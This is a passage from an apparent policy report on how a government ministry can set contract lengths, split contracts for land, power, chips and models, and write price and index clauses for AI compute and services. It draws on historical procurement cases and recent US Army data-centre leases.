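Natural gas gives better evidence on uncertainty. Crocker and Masten (1988), in *Mitigating Contractual Hazards*, studied contracts between well owners and pipeline companies. Many included take-or-pay clauses, which give the pipeline a one-sided option to refuse gas by paying a set sum. If that sum equals the well owner's loss from having to sell elsewhere, the pipeline refuses gas only when refusing saves it more than the owner loses.

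Federal price limits upset this balance. Pipelines that could not offer well owners a higher price competed with other terms, such as larger take-or-pay commitments, which made it too expensive for them to refuse gas. Crocker and Masten estimated that these distorted terms shortened contracts by 14 years on average, and that the uncertainty after the 1973 Arab oil embargo shortened them by another three. In this market, badly priced exit rights affected contract length much more than a major price shock did. The ministry should settle the cost of leaving before the number of years, because a ten-year contract with a fair break clause can bind it less than a five-year contract with a heavy take-or-pay commitment.

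Technology may make long commitments less attractive. In a 1994 survey of British engineering subcontractors, Bruce Lyons found that firms making advanced products were less likely to have a formal contract with their main customer. One explanation is that such products are harder to specify in advance.

### What a short term buys

A short contract lets the ministry adapt when its needs change, and it makes suppliers compete again. It also lets officials use what they have learned, as the Pentagon's Maven officials did in their follow-on contracts.

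The coal market shows the cost of giving up these chances. When coal prices dropped in the early 1980s, contract prices tied to labour and material costs stayed high. Most of the agreements remained intact, so buyers kept paying more than the market price.

Frequent competition has a price too, because the ministry must pay its switching cost each time it moves. Suppose again that the market price of the service starts at 100 million a year and falls 30% a year. Each new contract fixes the price at the market level on the day of signing, and the ministry changes supplier every time. Over six years it would pay the following totals, in millions:

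| Contract length | Service alone | With a switching cost of 20 | With a switching cost of 40 | With a switching cost of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 294 | 394 | 494 | 794 |
| 2 years | 346 | 386 | 426 | 546 |
| 3 years | 403 | 423 | 443 | 503 |
| 6 years | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

With a switching cost of 40 million, two-year contracts are cheapest. One-year contracts spend too much on switching, and a six-year contract leaves the ministry paying 100 million a year for a service that sells for 17 million by the end. To match the cost of two-year contracts, a six-year contract would have to be 29% cheaper from the start.

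An incumbent supplier can raise its price by up to the ministry's switching cost and still keep the business, so staying does not necessarily avoid that cost. If the ministry has invested heavily in the system, a short term exposes it to hold-up at every renewal. The ministry can reduce that risk by lowering its switching cost or, while several suppliers still want the work, by negotiating a right to renew at a capped price.

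### What waiting is worth

A commitment that the ministry cannot undo also takes away its chance to decide later with better information. Economists call this chance a real option, after the options in finance, which give the right, but not the duty, to buy or sell at a set price.

Suppose the ministry can spend 200 million on its own site now or decide in a year, when it will know whether it still needs one. The site is equally likely to be worth 360 million or, if cheaper alternatives appear, 80 million. Its average value is 220 million, so building now brings an expected gain of 20 million and would pass a simple cost-benefit test.

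If the ministry waits, it builds only in the good case, so it gains 160 million half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 80 million. Discounted for a year at 8%, that is worth 74 million today. Waiting is worth 54 million more than building now, so the ministry should wait unless a year without the site would cost it more than that.

The result depends on how uncertain the site's future value is and on how much the ministry could recover by selling it. If the site will be worth either 240 million or 200 million, the average is still 220 million, but waiting is worth only 18.5 million and building at once is better. In the original example, if the ministry could recover 150 million by selling an unwanted site, building now would have an expected gain of 55 million, and the advantage of waiting would shrink to 19 million.

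Waiting helps only if it brings useful information. A ministry that postpones its decision whenever a better model is about to appear will never buy anything. Delay can also be expensive when chips are scarce. For most services, a ministry can start using AI now and keep much of the benefit of waiting by signing a short first contract and deciding on the next one when it ends.

### Contracts that end when a set sum has been earned

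A government can also let the supplier's income determine the contract's length. *Disincentivising overbidding for toll road concessions* (2018), by the economics consultancy Oxera, describes early road concessions of this kind, which ended after a set number of vehicles or a set amount of revenue. Later versions count revenue at its present value, which gives less weight to money that arrives later.

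Engel, Fischer and Galetovic (2001) worked out the theory of variable-length concessions in *Least-Present-Value-of-Revenue Auctions and Highway Franchising*. The government fixes the tolls and the discount rate. Each firm bids the present value of the toll revenue it wants, and the lowest bid wins. The concession ends when the firm has collected that sum, so it lasts longer when traffic is lighter.

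The argument for this design is that traffic is hard to forecast and mostly outside the operator's control. Consultants expected 35,000 vehicles a day on the Dulles Greenway, a private toll road near Washington, but only 8,500 came. A firm with a fixed term will want extra payment for bearing this risk. Engel and colleagues simulated twenty-year concessions using Chilean data and put the extra payment at about a third of the construction cost, with estimates from 17% to 65% depending on how uncertain traffic was and how strongly firms disliked risk. They assumed that firms could not spread the risk across other investments. The design saves less where shareholders can.

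With a variable term, the government also knows roughly what it would owe for ending the contract early, which is the winning bid minus the revenue collected so far. In 1997, when Argentina wanted to end its fixed-term airport concessions early, estimates of fair compensation ranged from $40 million to $400 million.

Chile used the method in 1998 for a highway project between Santiago and the coast that would cost almost $400 million. Five firms took part, and the winner turned down the government's insurance against low traffic. The winning bid was below the estimated cost of building and maintaining the road. Engel and colleagues suggest that the government may have set the discount rate too high, so the rate should be chosen as carefully as the toll.

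For compute, a variable term makes sense only if the supplier's income depends on use. If the ministry is the only customer and pays the same sum every year, the supplier faces no demand risk. Suppose instead that a firm builds the 200 million site, leases space to several public bodies and keeps the rent until it has recovered its investment plus an 8% annual return. The concession lasts five years if the rent is 50.1 million a year, ten years at 29.8 million and twenty years at 20.4 million. Below 16 million a year, the rent doesn't cover the interest and the concession never ends, so the contract would need a maximum term.

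This design works badly for chips. If the 200 million went on chips instead, and they earned 50 million in the first year and 30% less each year after that, their income would have a present value of only 132 million at an 8% discount rate, even if they ran forever. No extension would repay the firm. Chips also use a lot of electricity, which makes each extra year expensive, whereas Engel and colleagues assumed that roads cost little to run.

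Engel and colleagues' main caveat is that a variable term weakens the incentive to maintain quality, which is a more serious problem for compute than for roads. A road operator that neglects potholes loses traffic but makes up the revenue in extra years, and a data centre with frequent outages could do the same. A government can inspect roads cheaply and could likewise measure how often power and cooling fail, but it would find it harder to judge technical support or the speed of a hardware upgrade. A variable term could therefore work for the land, building and grid connection, with chips and models contracted differently.

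### Legal limits on length

The law may limit the choice. The US Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing, distinguishes a firm commitment from an option to continue. Under a multiyear contract, an agency buys more than one year's requirement without having to exercise an option each year. The text published as *FAR Overhaul* limits these contracts to five program years. Civilian agencies must expect a reasonably firm and continuing need throughout the contract. The Defense Department can use them for supplies only if the design is stable and the technical risks are not excessive, conditions that are hard for fast-changing AI hardware to meet.

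An agency can also sign for one year and hold options to extend. Until 2025, the contract, including options, could not exceed five years unless agency procedures allowed it. Smith and Burkhart (*FAR Overhaul Series*, 2025) explain that the FAR overhaul removed this limit, so contracting officers can now add a sixth or seventh option year unless agency rules forbid it.

The new text is not yet a final rule, and the government has given no date for one, but nearly all agencies already apply it through temporary deviations. The White House budget office announced the first of three releases of proposed rules in June 2026 (OMB, 2026). The part on contract length followed on 18 September, with comments due by 19 October, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

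Another provision bars contracting officers from using options when market prices are likely to change significantly. Read literally, this would rule out options at preset prices for many AI services. Before exercising an existing option, an officer must also find its price fair under current market conditions. Agreements that commit an agency to no purchases, such as the Army's with Palantir, are not multiyear contracts in the FAR's sense, and separate laws govern land leases. The Defense Department's supplement, *Part 217* (2026), has a separate section on multiyear contracts for renewable electricity.

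The European Union's Concessions Directive of 2014 requires governments to limit the length of every concession. A concession of more than five years may last no longer than the operator could reasonably be expected to need to recover its investment with a return. Under the financing calculation for the ministry's site, which assumes an 8% return, an operator that could expect 29.8 million a year after running costs could justify ten years, and one that could expect 20.4 million could justify twenty.

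The directive counts investments made during the concession as well as those made at the start. An operator could therefore argue that each new set of chips justifies more years. A ministry can prevent this by stating in the tender which investments count and how long each will take to pay off.

The directive applies only where the operator bears a real risk of not recovering its costs. If the ministry simply pays for a service, the EU's ordinary procurement rules apply. They generally limit framework agreements, which set terms for later orders, to four years. The European Commission planned to propose new procurement rules in 2026, so officials should check the current text before relying on these limits.

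### A rule of thumb

The ministry should commit to each part of an agreement only for as long as the supplier needs to recover investment it could not recover elsewhere, and never for longer than that part will be useful. For a purpose-built site and power supply, that could be fifteen to twenty years, or far fewer if other tenants would take the site. For chips bought for the ministry, the limit is their working life, perhaps five years. For a standard AI service, the supplier invests little specifically for the ministry, so two or three years is a sensible starting point, with a notice period if the law allows one.

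A shortage justifies a longer commitment, but only for the minimum quantity the ministry is certain to use, and only with a supplier that can afford to keep its promise. A large discount can justify one too. In the six-year example, the discount would have to exceed 29%, and would have to be larger still if prices fall faster than 30% a year.

When the ministry has invested more than its supplier in work that would lose much of its value if the ministry changed supplier, such as connecting dozens of databases to one system, a short contract may leave the ministry more exposed than the supplier. The ministry should then seek a right to renew that it alone can use. Where nobody else would want an asset and nobody can predict how long the ministry will need it, as with a secure data centre on government land, the government should consider owning the asset.

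## Splitting land, power, chips and models into separate contracts

A ministry that commits to each part of an agreement only for as long as that part requires will have several end dates. It can put the parts in separate contracts, or in one contract with a separate schedule for each. Either way, it must decide what each part covers and who is responsible for making them work together.

### Seven parts with different lives

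A full AI agreement can have up to seven parts. The figures in this table for how long each part lasts are round numbers for planning, and the suitable contract lengths follow the rule of thumb.

| Part | Typical life | Suitable commitment | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Indefinite | 20 to 25 years | The time a tenant needs to pay for the building |
| Building and cooling | 20 to 30 years, with new cooling equipment after about 15 | 15 to 20 years | Loan repayments, and whether other tenants would take the space |
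| Power plant and grid connection | 25 to 40 years (batteries 10 to 15) | 15 to 20 years | Whether the plant could sell its power to someone else |
| Chips and servers | About 5 years | 3 to 5 years | The chips' working life |
| Cloud platform, the software that manages computing and storage | Changes continuously | 2 to 3 years | The cost of moving data and retraining staff |
| AI model | A few months in the lead, and often a year or two before the supplier withdraws it | A year or less, with no minimum purchase | How soon a rival does better on the ministry's own test |
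| Application, the program that staff use | 3 to 5 years before a major rewrite | 2 to 3 years | The cost of rebuilding connections to databases |

Few buyers need seven contracts. A ministry that buys a finished service, such as document summarisation, gets the last four parts together and can sign for two or three years. It should still ask for the right to change the model during that time. The building and its cooling belong in one contract because neither is much use without the other.

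A good place to divide an agreement is where a new supplier could take over one part without redesigning the rest. Chips and buildings can be hard to separate in this way because new chips may need more power and cooling than the building was designed to provide. A rack holding four servers with Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 40 kilowatts and can be cooled by air. Nvidia's later GB200 rack draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, and in 2025 the company announced a 600-kilowatt design for 2027. A building designed only for the H100 rack would need expensive alterations to house the later ones. The ministry should therefore specify the power per rack, type of cooling and floor strength in the building contract, with room to spare.

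### The Army's exchange of land for computing power

The US Army is trying to let developers pay for land with computing power, which would combine the longest-lived part of an AI agreement with one of the shortest-lived.

In January 2026 the U.S. Army invited bids for data centres at four bases: Fort Bliss and Fort Hood in Texas, Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Under its *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), a tenant would finance, build and run a data centre for 50 years, then remove it and restore the land. The tenant could pay rent in cash, in kind or both, but the rent had to be worth at least the market rate determined by the Army's own appraisal. The project had to be viable without any Army money.

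In March the Army chose two companies for exclusive negotiations. The investment firm Carlyle would build on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, and CyrusOne, a data-centre operator owned by funds that KKR and BlackRock manage, would build on about 1,201 acres at Dugway. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) gave fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2029 as the first years of operation and described the deal as not yet final.

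An Army spokesperson told the news site Truthout that the Army would take its rent as a share of the computing capacity and that the developers could sell the excess. Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* also quoted Tyson Slocum of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who feared that developers would get the land for well below market rates. The Army responded that it avoids the cost of building data centres itself. It saves money this way only to the extent that it would otherwise have bought the same amount of computing.

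The planned size of the Fort Bliss project has varied. Army officials said in April that they wanted about 100 megawatts of computing by late 2027 and that the complex would need 3 gigawatts of electricity by 2029, according to The Texas Tribune. Carlyle would use most of the capacity, and the military would have a more secure portion. In *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center*, Escobar (2026), the area's member of Congress, put the size at nearly 2.5 gigawatts and complained that key details were still unsettled. The cost is also unclear. Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers* repeats a Financial Times figure of $2 billion for each project. The 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah involves more than $100 billion, so $2 billion could pay for only a small first stage at Fort Bliss.

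The Army then changed its offer. In June it sought developers for power plants alone at seven other bases, typically on 50-year leases. The plants would sell power to the commercial grid in normal times and supply the base for at least 14 days in an outage (U.S. Army, *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience*, 2026). In November it offered land at nine bases for 25 years, with a possible extension. Bids are due by 18 January 2027 (Cook, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, 2026). The Army prefers a power plant and data centre together and will accept a power plant alone. It will not consider a data centre alone (notice quoted in Wilkins, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*, 2026).

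Shortening a land contract from 50 years to 25 costs a developer relatively little. If a firm spends 200 million on a site and wants an 8% return, it needs 18.7 million a year over 25 years or 16.3 million a year over 50. The longer term lowers that annual requirement by only 13% but commits the land for another 25 years.

As of early December 2026, the Dugway deal was still conditional, according to the county project list cited in *The Army greenlit a large data center in Tooele County* (Banta, 2026). The status of the Fort Bliss deal is less certain. *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom* (In These Times, 7 December) reports that the Army has leased the land to Carlyle, crediting a Military.com reporter. But the Army had told Truthout that it must complete an environmental review before signing any final lease, and in May it did not expect to finish that review until the end of the year.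 Until the Army confirms a signed lease, it is safer to treat the deal as unfinished.

### What a share of computing power means when the chips change

A developer that replaces its chips every five years will install ten sets over 50 years. The January notice does not mention chip replacement, and the Army has not announced its percentage share or, more importantly, how it will measure that share.

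Suppose a site opens with 20,000 chips and the landlord receives 5%, or 1,000 of them. Every five years the developer replaces all the chips with a set that does four times as much work. After ten years the site can do as much work as 320,000 of the original chips. The landlord's position then depends on the wording:

| The landlord is entitled to | What it has after ten years, in original chips | Share of the site |
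|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount of computing | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 5% of the site's computing capacity | 16,000 | 5% |
| 5% of the power and floor space | Depends on the chips it buys for itself | Depends on the chips it buys |

A percentage of computing capacity looks safest for the landlord, but it has two gaps. First, it may cover only the project's first stage. At Fort Bliss, 5% of a 100-megawatt first stage would be 5 megawatts, while 5% of the planned 3 gigawatts would be 150 megawatts. Second, the landlord's portion may be kept separate for security, so the developer could install new chips in its commercial halls and leave the old ones in the government's. A lease could prevent this by requiring the government's chips to be, on average, no older than those serving commercial customers.

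Payment in kind also makes the rent hard to compare with the land's market value. Analysts told CoStar, a property-data company, that it makes a project's income harder to predict and value than cash rent does (CoStar's *Pentagon's real estate mission*). For example, if the land is worth 10 million a year and the developer supplies a fixed amount of computing worth 10 million in the first year, a 30% annual fall in the price of computing would reduce the payment's value to 2.4 million in the fifth year and 0.4 million in the tenth. The amount of computing would have to grow 43% a year to keep the rent level. In a shortage the landlord would gain instead, as it would have when chip rents rose in 2026. A cash minimum, with the computing valued regularly, would protect the landlord if prices fell and let it keep the gain if they rose.

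The U.S. Air Force leases land for AI data centres but does not promise to use them, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*. An Air Force unit that wanted computing from one of the data centres would sign a separate agreement. The Air Force does require the first right to buy power during a grid outage, at a price the two sides would settle separately. In April 2026 it offered 4,700 acres at three bases in Alaska for cash rent at market value, CoStar reported.

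The Air Force's method gives the land a clear price and lets each unit buy computing when it needs it, from whichever supplier is best. But the Air Force gives up guaranteed secure capacity on the base, which may be worth a lot in a shortage. An agency that wants both could take rent in cash and buy an option on a set percentage of capacity, at a price that follows the market.

According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the Department of Energy asked for one to two years of construction on its land in Idaho and an initial operating lease of at least ten years, renewable only after a formal review. One of the department's suggested layouts let developers build a data centre quickly and add dedicated power later.

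### The case for one contract

Buyers often prefer one contract because it makes one company answerable when something fails. If a ministry has five suppliers and its AI service goes down, each supplier may blame another. A delay under one contract can also cause losses under another. A ministry that rents chips for 50 million a year and then waits six months for electricity has paid 25 million for idle chips. Under a single contract, the company would bear that loss.

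A single contract for construction and operation can also lead to a better building. In *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership* (2003), Oliver Hart worked out when this happens by considering a builder who can make two kinds of choice that the contract does not cover. One kind lowers running costs and improves the service, such as installing more efficient cooling. The other lowers running costs but worsens the service, such as leaving out a backup pump that needs regular maintenance. A firm that builds and then operates pays the running costs, so it has a reason to make both kinds of choice, while a firm that only builds has no reason to make either.

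A single contract for building and operating works best when the buyer can measure the service well enough to punish harmful shortcuts, while separate contracts work best when the buyer can describe the building precisely but cannot measure the service. In a data centre, the buyer can measure power and cooling by the minute, so the same firm can sensibly build and operate them. The quality of an AI model's work is much harder to specify years in advance, and skill at cooling servers has little to do with it.

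The Army's refusal of stand-alone data centres has a similar logic. A data centre cannot run without power, and a power plant needs a buyer for its electricity to repay its loans. But the two can have different owners, as they will at Paducah.

### What happened when governments bundled information technology

British governments tried bundling IT on a large scale. Under the Private Finance Initiative (PFI), a form of PPP that began in 1992, private firms financed and ran hospitals, schools, prisons and computer systems. In *PFI: meeting the investment challenge* (2003), the Treasury concluded that PFI was unsuitable for IT and advised departments not to use it for that purpose. IT changed too fast for a department to define what it would need over a long contract. Computer systems were also so closely tied to a department's other work that it was hard to tell which failures were the supplier's.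 Because most of the cost lay in running the systems, there was little upfront capital for private lenders to finance and supervise.

The Treasury had a clear example in the magistrates' courts of England and Wales. In 1998 the department in charge signed a PFI contract with ICL, worth £184 million over ten and a half years, for a system called Libra, covering everything from office computers to case-handling software. The National Audit Office reported in 2003 that the expected cost had more than doubled to £390 million. By then the department had split the work between three companies. ICL kept the computers and networks, a second company took the software, and a third had the job of joining them. Only ICL had bid for the original contract, so weak competition may explain part of the overrun.

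A large bundled contract can also work reliably but at a high price. In 2004 the Inland Revenue, which merged into the UK tax authority HMRC a year later, gave most of its IT to the consultancy Capgemini under a contract called Aspire. The National Audit Office found in 2014 that HMRC had spent £7.9 billion on it over ten years. The tax systems had stayed stable, but the suppliers had made higher profits than HMRC had planned, and HMRC had rarely tested their prices against competitors. The auditors also warned that HMRC was short of the skills to manage many smaller contracts.

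In January 2014, the British government barred departments from signing IT contracts worth more than £100 million without an exceptional reason, and from signing new hosting contracts longer than two years. A company that supplied a service could not also integrate services in the same part of government, because it would be judging its own work against its rivals'.

The Pentagon's Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract was another kind of bundle, which would have given one company the whole department's cloud computing. The Pentagon asked for bids in July 2018 on a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It argued that several clouds would be harder to secure and connect. Microsoft won in October 2019, Amazon sued, and a court stopped the work in February 2020. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021, saying that its needs and the cloud industry had changed.

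The successor, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, went to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022, nearly four and a half years after the first request for bids. The four companies compete for individual orders under a shared ceiling of $9 billion.

JEDI is weak evidence about how well a single supplier performs, because the contract never properly ran. The department's inspector general found in 2020 that choosing one supplier had been lawful, and Amazon's lawsuit rested partly on its claim that President Trump had interfered. JEDI is better evidence about the problems of awarding everything to one company for ten years. The losers have billions of dollars at stake and so a strong reason to sue, and the requirements go out of date during the litigation. JEDI's successor divided the work among rival suppliers of the same thing, which is different from dividing it by asset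 life. A ministry can do both, for example by renting chips from one company and buying models from several.

### How splitting fails

HealthCare.gov, the US government's health-insurance website, is a well-known failure of separate contracts. The health department's inspector general counted 60 contracts behind it. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which ran the project, had not appointed a lead company to integrate the pieces. Some officials believed the main software contractor was doing that job, but the contractor did not think so. Only six people enrolled on the day the site opened in October 2013. The agency then appointed a lead integrator, and the site was working for most users about two months after it opened.

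The agency could have kept the contracts separate and still avoided much of this if it had had a person with the authority and technical knowledge to decide which part was at fault.

British departments made a related mistake after 2010, when they replaced their single IT contracts with a few "towers", such as one for networks and another for desktop computers, and hired another company to coordinate them. In 2015 the Government Digital Service criticised this model because departments had split up their old contracts without first working out what their users needed. The departments still had large contracts, and they had handed the knowledge of how the pieces fitted together to the coordinating company.

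Splitting also fails when one supplier controls the connection between two parts. A ministry may hold separate contracts for chips and models and still be unable to change either, because its software uses Nvidia's programming tools and would need rewriting for another company's chips. The same happens when an application depends on features that only one model offers, or when only one cloud platform hosts the model the ministry has approved. The ministry then has to renew the contracts together, even though they have different end dates.

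Before signing, a ministry can check whether two parts are separable by asking a second supplier to replace one of them in a trial. If the document service can switch to a rival's model in two weeks and still pass the caseworkers' test, the two parts can have separate contracts. If the switch takes eight months, the ministry should either pay for a standard connection or treat the two parts as one and give them the same end date.

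The main cost of splitting is paying the engineers who would run such trials. In the earlier six-year example, two-year contracts cost 174 million less than a fixed six-year contract, even after paying 40 million for each switch. If combining the service with the site would force the ministry to fix the service price for six years, splitting would be less expensive as long as coordination cost less than 29 million a year. A team of twenty engineers at 150,000 each costs 3 million a year.

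Those sums apply only if the ministry can hire the engineers. A ministry that cannot should use fewer contracts, perhaps a long one for the site and power and a short one for a finished service. This still separates the parts that last twenty years from those that change every few months, and it leaves only one boundary between contracts to manage. The ministry should order chips only after the electricity is on, or make the site's developer pay for any that stand idle.

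## Setting prices and upgrades that follow the market

Each of the ministry's contracts needs its own price rule, because some suppliers' costs fall during a contract and others' do not. A firm that spent 200 million on a site still has to recover the money even if similar sites later become cheaper to build. A firm that supplies an AI service can switch to a cheaper model, so its costs fall along with its rivals'. The ministry can therefore agree a fixed twenty-year rent for the site, but the price of its document service should be able to change.

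### Fixed prices

A fixed price is easy to administer and rewards the supplier for cutting its costs. The ministry needs no price data after signing, but it needs a price forecast beforehand. If the forecast missed a 30% annual fall in the market price, the ministry would overpay by 223 million over five years.

A supplier held to a fixed price can deliver less for it, for example by sending the ministry's documents to a smaller model, slowing the service at busy times or capping monthly use. The temptation is greatest when market prices have risen and other customers would pay more. The economist Victor Goldberg, whose work Crocker and Masten summarise, called this post-agreement jockeying. He also argued that fixed prices lead each side to waste money before signing on forecasts that help it bargain but add nothing to the product.

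For AI services, a fixed price suits terms of about a year, or longer during a shortage. The ministry should keep running its own test of 500 documents throughout the contract, since a fixed price protects it only if the quality stays the same.

### Two long fixed prices based on forecasts

California shows what can happen when a government fixes prices for years based on a forecast. The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act (PURPA), which the US Congress passed in 1978, made electricity companies buy power from small independent producers. The price could be as high as the company's avoided cost, which is what it would otherwise have spent to generate or buy the same power. Producers that needed loans to build plants wanted to know the price years in advance, so someone had to forecast the avoided cost.

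In November 1982 California's regulator tentatively proposed using a five-year forecast of the electricity companies' costs to set prices (California Public Utilities Commission, 1983). The contract it approved in September 1983, Interim Standard Offer No. 4, let producers fix their energy price for up to ten years and also paid them a fixed amount for capacity, meaning their ability to deliver power when needed. The forecasts assumed that oil and gas prices would keep rising. Any qualifying producer could sign, so the regulator had set the price without limiting the quantity of power.

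California's legislature later found, in *CA Pub Util Code Section 2821.5*, that the regulator had suspended the offer in April 1985 because there was too much capacity and the prices were too high. Oil prices roughly halved in 1986, but the signed contracts remained in force. *PURPA Reform* (1995), an article in the Energy Law Journal, cites an estimate that PURPA contracts, including those outside California, had cost $38 billion too much. The estimate came from the electricity companies' lobby, which wanted Congress to repeal the law.

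The California Public Utilities Commission eventually rejected long forecasts in its *Decision Adopting a New Standard Offer Contract for Qualifying Facilities* (2020) because they depend on many "unknown and unknowable variables". Producers can now take the market price on the day they deliver, or a fixed energy price based on the average market price of the previous three years. The contract lasts at most twelve years for new plants and seven for existing ones.

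An average of past prices would not work for AI. If prices fall 30% a year, the average of the last three years is more than twice today's price, so the ministry would overpay from the first day.

Spain made a similar promise to investors in solar power and then broke it. A 2007 royal decree guaranteed solar plants a price of 42 to 44 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 25 years, adjusted for inflation. That was about ten times the wholesale price of electricity. The government had planned for about 400 megawatts of solar panels, but by the end of 2008 investors had installed more than 3,000. The price of solar panels fell by about three-quarters between 2009 and 2014, while the guaranteed price for existing plants kept rising with inflation.

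Spain also kept household electricity bills below the cost of supply. The accumulated shortfall, only part of which came from solar, passed €25 billion by 2013. In 2010 the government capped the hours for which existing solar plants could earn the guaranteed price. In 2013 it abolished the guarantee and instead gave investors what it considered a reasonable return, about 7.4% a year before tax over a plant's life.

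Spanish courts upheld the cuts. Foreign investors filed about fifty arbitration claims, mostly under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments abroad, with inconsistent results. In 2016 a tribunal rejected a claim by the investor Charanne over the 2010 cuts. In 2017 another awarded €128 million to the investment firm Eiser over the 2013 reform, but a review panel annulled the award in 2020 because an arbitrator had not disclosed his links to a firm that supplied expert evidence. Spain has resisted paying the awards against it, and the European Commission regards such payments as illegal state aid. Investors have therefore tried to collect through courts in Australia, Britain and the United States.

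A ministry that buys AI could repeat part of this history. AI prices fall faster than solar panel prices did, and a later government would face the same pressure to cut payments that look absurdly high. The risk of too many orders is also similar if any official can order an AI service at a price set years earlier. From 2009, Germany handled this risk by adjusting the guaranteed price for new solar plants based on recent construction, without cutting the price for older ones. A ministry could do the same by pricing each new order at that day's market rate.

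The comparison with solar power fails for an existing supplier's costs. When panels became cheaper, existing solar plants saved nothing, so Spain's cuts took money that their owners needed to repay loans. When AI models become cheaper, a supplier can use them to serve its existing customers. A price that follows the market is therefore fair to the supplier of the document service, but it would treat the builder of the site much as Spain treated solar investors. Chips are more like the site, because their owner must buy newer ones to benefit from improved efficiency.

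### Indexes

An index clause adjusts the price by a formula based on published figures. It needs a data source that neither side controls, a starting value and a rule for replacing the index if it is no longer published. It works well only if the index follows the price of what the buyer is buying, as coal buyers in the United States discovered.

*Price Adjustment in Long-Term Contracts* (Joskow, 1988) and *The Performance of Long-Term Contracts* (Joskow, 1990) compared the prices in existing coal contracts with those in newly signed ones. Among 158 contracts with an identifiable method of adjustment, 78% had a base price that rose with production costs such as labour, materials and explosives. This kept contract prices fairly close to the market during the 1970s. The method failed in the early 1980s, when falling oil prices reduced the demand for coal. The market price of coal dropped but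 those production costs did not, so buyers were left paying more than the market price.

Most of the later contracts that Kozhevnikova and Lange studied also used a base price with escalation, so the industry did not abandon such formulas after the episode. An AI contract whose price rises with consumer prices would repeat the coal buyers' mistake on a larger scale. At 3% inflation, the ministry's 100 million bill would reach 113 million in the fifth year, when the market price in the earlier example would be 24 million.

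Parties can also leave the price to later negotiation. Crocker and Masten (1991), in *Pretia ex Machina?*, found that open-ended renegotiation of the price was most common in longer natural gas contracts where the future was especially uncertain. Precise formulas were less common in contracts with large minimum purchases. They argue that a buyer with little freedom over quantity needs more freedom over price. By this reasoning, if the ministry promises a minimum volume in return for a discount, it should insist on a price that can change, while a contract with no minimum can have a simpler formula.

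Research by Keith Crocker and Kenneth Reynolds on US Air Force purchases of jet engines for F-15 and F-16 fighters found a similar pattern. Contracts left prices more open when the technology was uncertain, and fixed them more tightly when the Air Force had no alternative supplier or the contractor had a record of lawsuits. These studies show what experienced buyers chose, but don't prove that their choices saved money. They suggest that a ministry with several possible AI suppliers can more safely leave terms open than one that depends on a single firm.

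### Chip-hours, tokens and tasks

Three kinds of index are available for AI, and they can move in opposite directions. The relationship between them is:

cost of a task = tokens per task × chip-hours per token × rent per chip-hour

An index of chip rents covers only the last term. A token index covers the last two, plus the supplier's profit margin. An index of the cost of a completed task covers all three terms.

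Suppose that half of the ministry's price of 5 per document pays for the model, and the other half pays for support, security and checking. Over a year, chip rents rise 40%, but better models need only a tenth of the chip time per document, so the cost of the model's work falls to 14% of its starting level (1.4 × 0.1). If the model's half of the price follows chip rents, the price per document rises to 6 and the annual bill to 120 million, including 70 million for model work that now costs the supplier a small fraction of that. If that half instead follows the cost of the model's work, the price falls to 2.85 and the bill to 57 million.

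A chip-hour index is right for a ministry that rents chips to run its own models, because the ministry keeps the benefit when a model needs less chip time. The ministry still has to choose whose index to use. On a rent of 50 million a year, the recent gap between Ornn's and SemiAnalysis's figures for the B200 chip would come to 10 million a year.

A token index is easier to obtain than a task index but can mislead in a subtler way. A newer model may cost half as much per token but use four times as many tokens because it works through more steps before answering. The index would fall by half while the cost of each summary doubled.

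### A price clause for the document service

The ministry could write the following clause into its contract. The price per document has two parts, each starting at 2.5:

- The model part changes once a year in proportion to a task index. The index is the cost, at published prices, of having the ministry's 500 test documents summarised by the cheapest rival model that scores at least 85% on its test.
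- The service part changes once a year in proportion to a public index of wages.

The model part cannot fall by more than half or rise by more than 10% in any year. A study by Goldberg and John Erickson found that some petroleum coke contracts similarly set minimum and maximum prices for later negotiations.

The table compares the clause with a fixed price and with a price that follows the market without limits, over five years in which wages rise 3% a year and the ministry processes 20 million documents a year.

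| Cost of the model's work | Fixed price | Price clause | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 13-fold a year | 500 | 362 | 320 |
| Rises 30% a year for two years, then falls 30% a year | 500 | 532 | 566 |

*All figures in millions.*

In the first row, the clause saves the ministry 138 million compared with the fixed price. The ministry still pays 42 million more than the market price because the clause limits how quickly the model part can fall. In the second row, a fixed price would be cheapest, but only if the supplier kept delivering at a loss. The limit on increases saves the ministry 34 million compared with the market price. A ministry that fears a shortage more than it values price cuts could ask for a tighter limit on increases and offer a tighter limit on falls in return.

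A supplier can weaken the clause during negotiation, most easily by reducing the share of the price that follows the index. If the ministry accepts that the model accounts for only a fifth of the cost, even a free model would lower the price by just 20%. The supplier could also ask to average the index over two years, which delays every cut, or to count only rivals with the same security approval, which may leave none. An introductory price of one dollar, like those some AI developers have offered US agencies, would also give the formula no realistic base.

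If the ministry runs the index, the supplier may suspect the caseworkers of marking rivals generously to lower the price, so an independent tester should hold the test documents and mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The documents also have to stay secret, or suppliers could tune their models to them.

### Benchmarking clauses

A benchmarking clause resets the price or quality by comparison with the current market. Unlike an index, it relies on someone to find comparable services and judge the differences. Most of the evidence comes from British PFI contracts, many of which tested the price of services such as cleaning and catering every five to seven years, either by benchmarking or by inviting rivals to bid (market testing).

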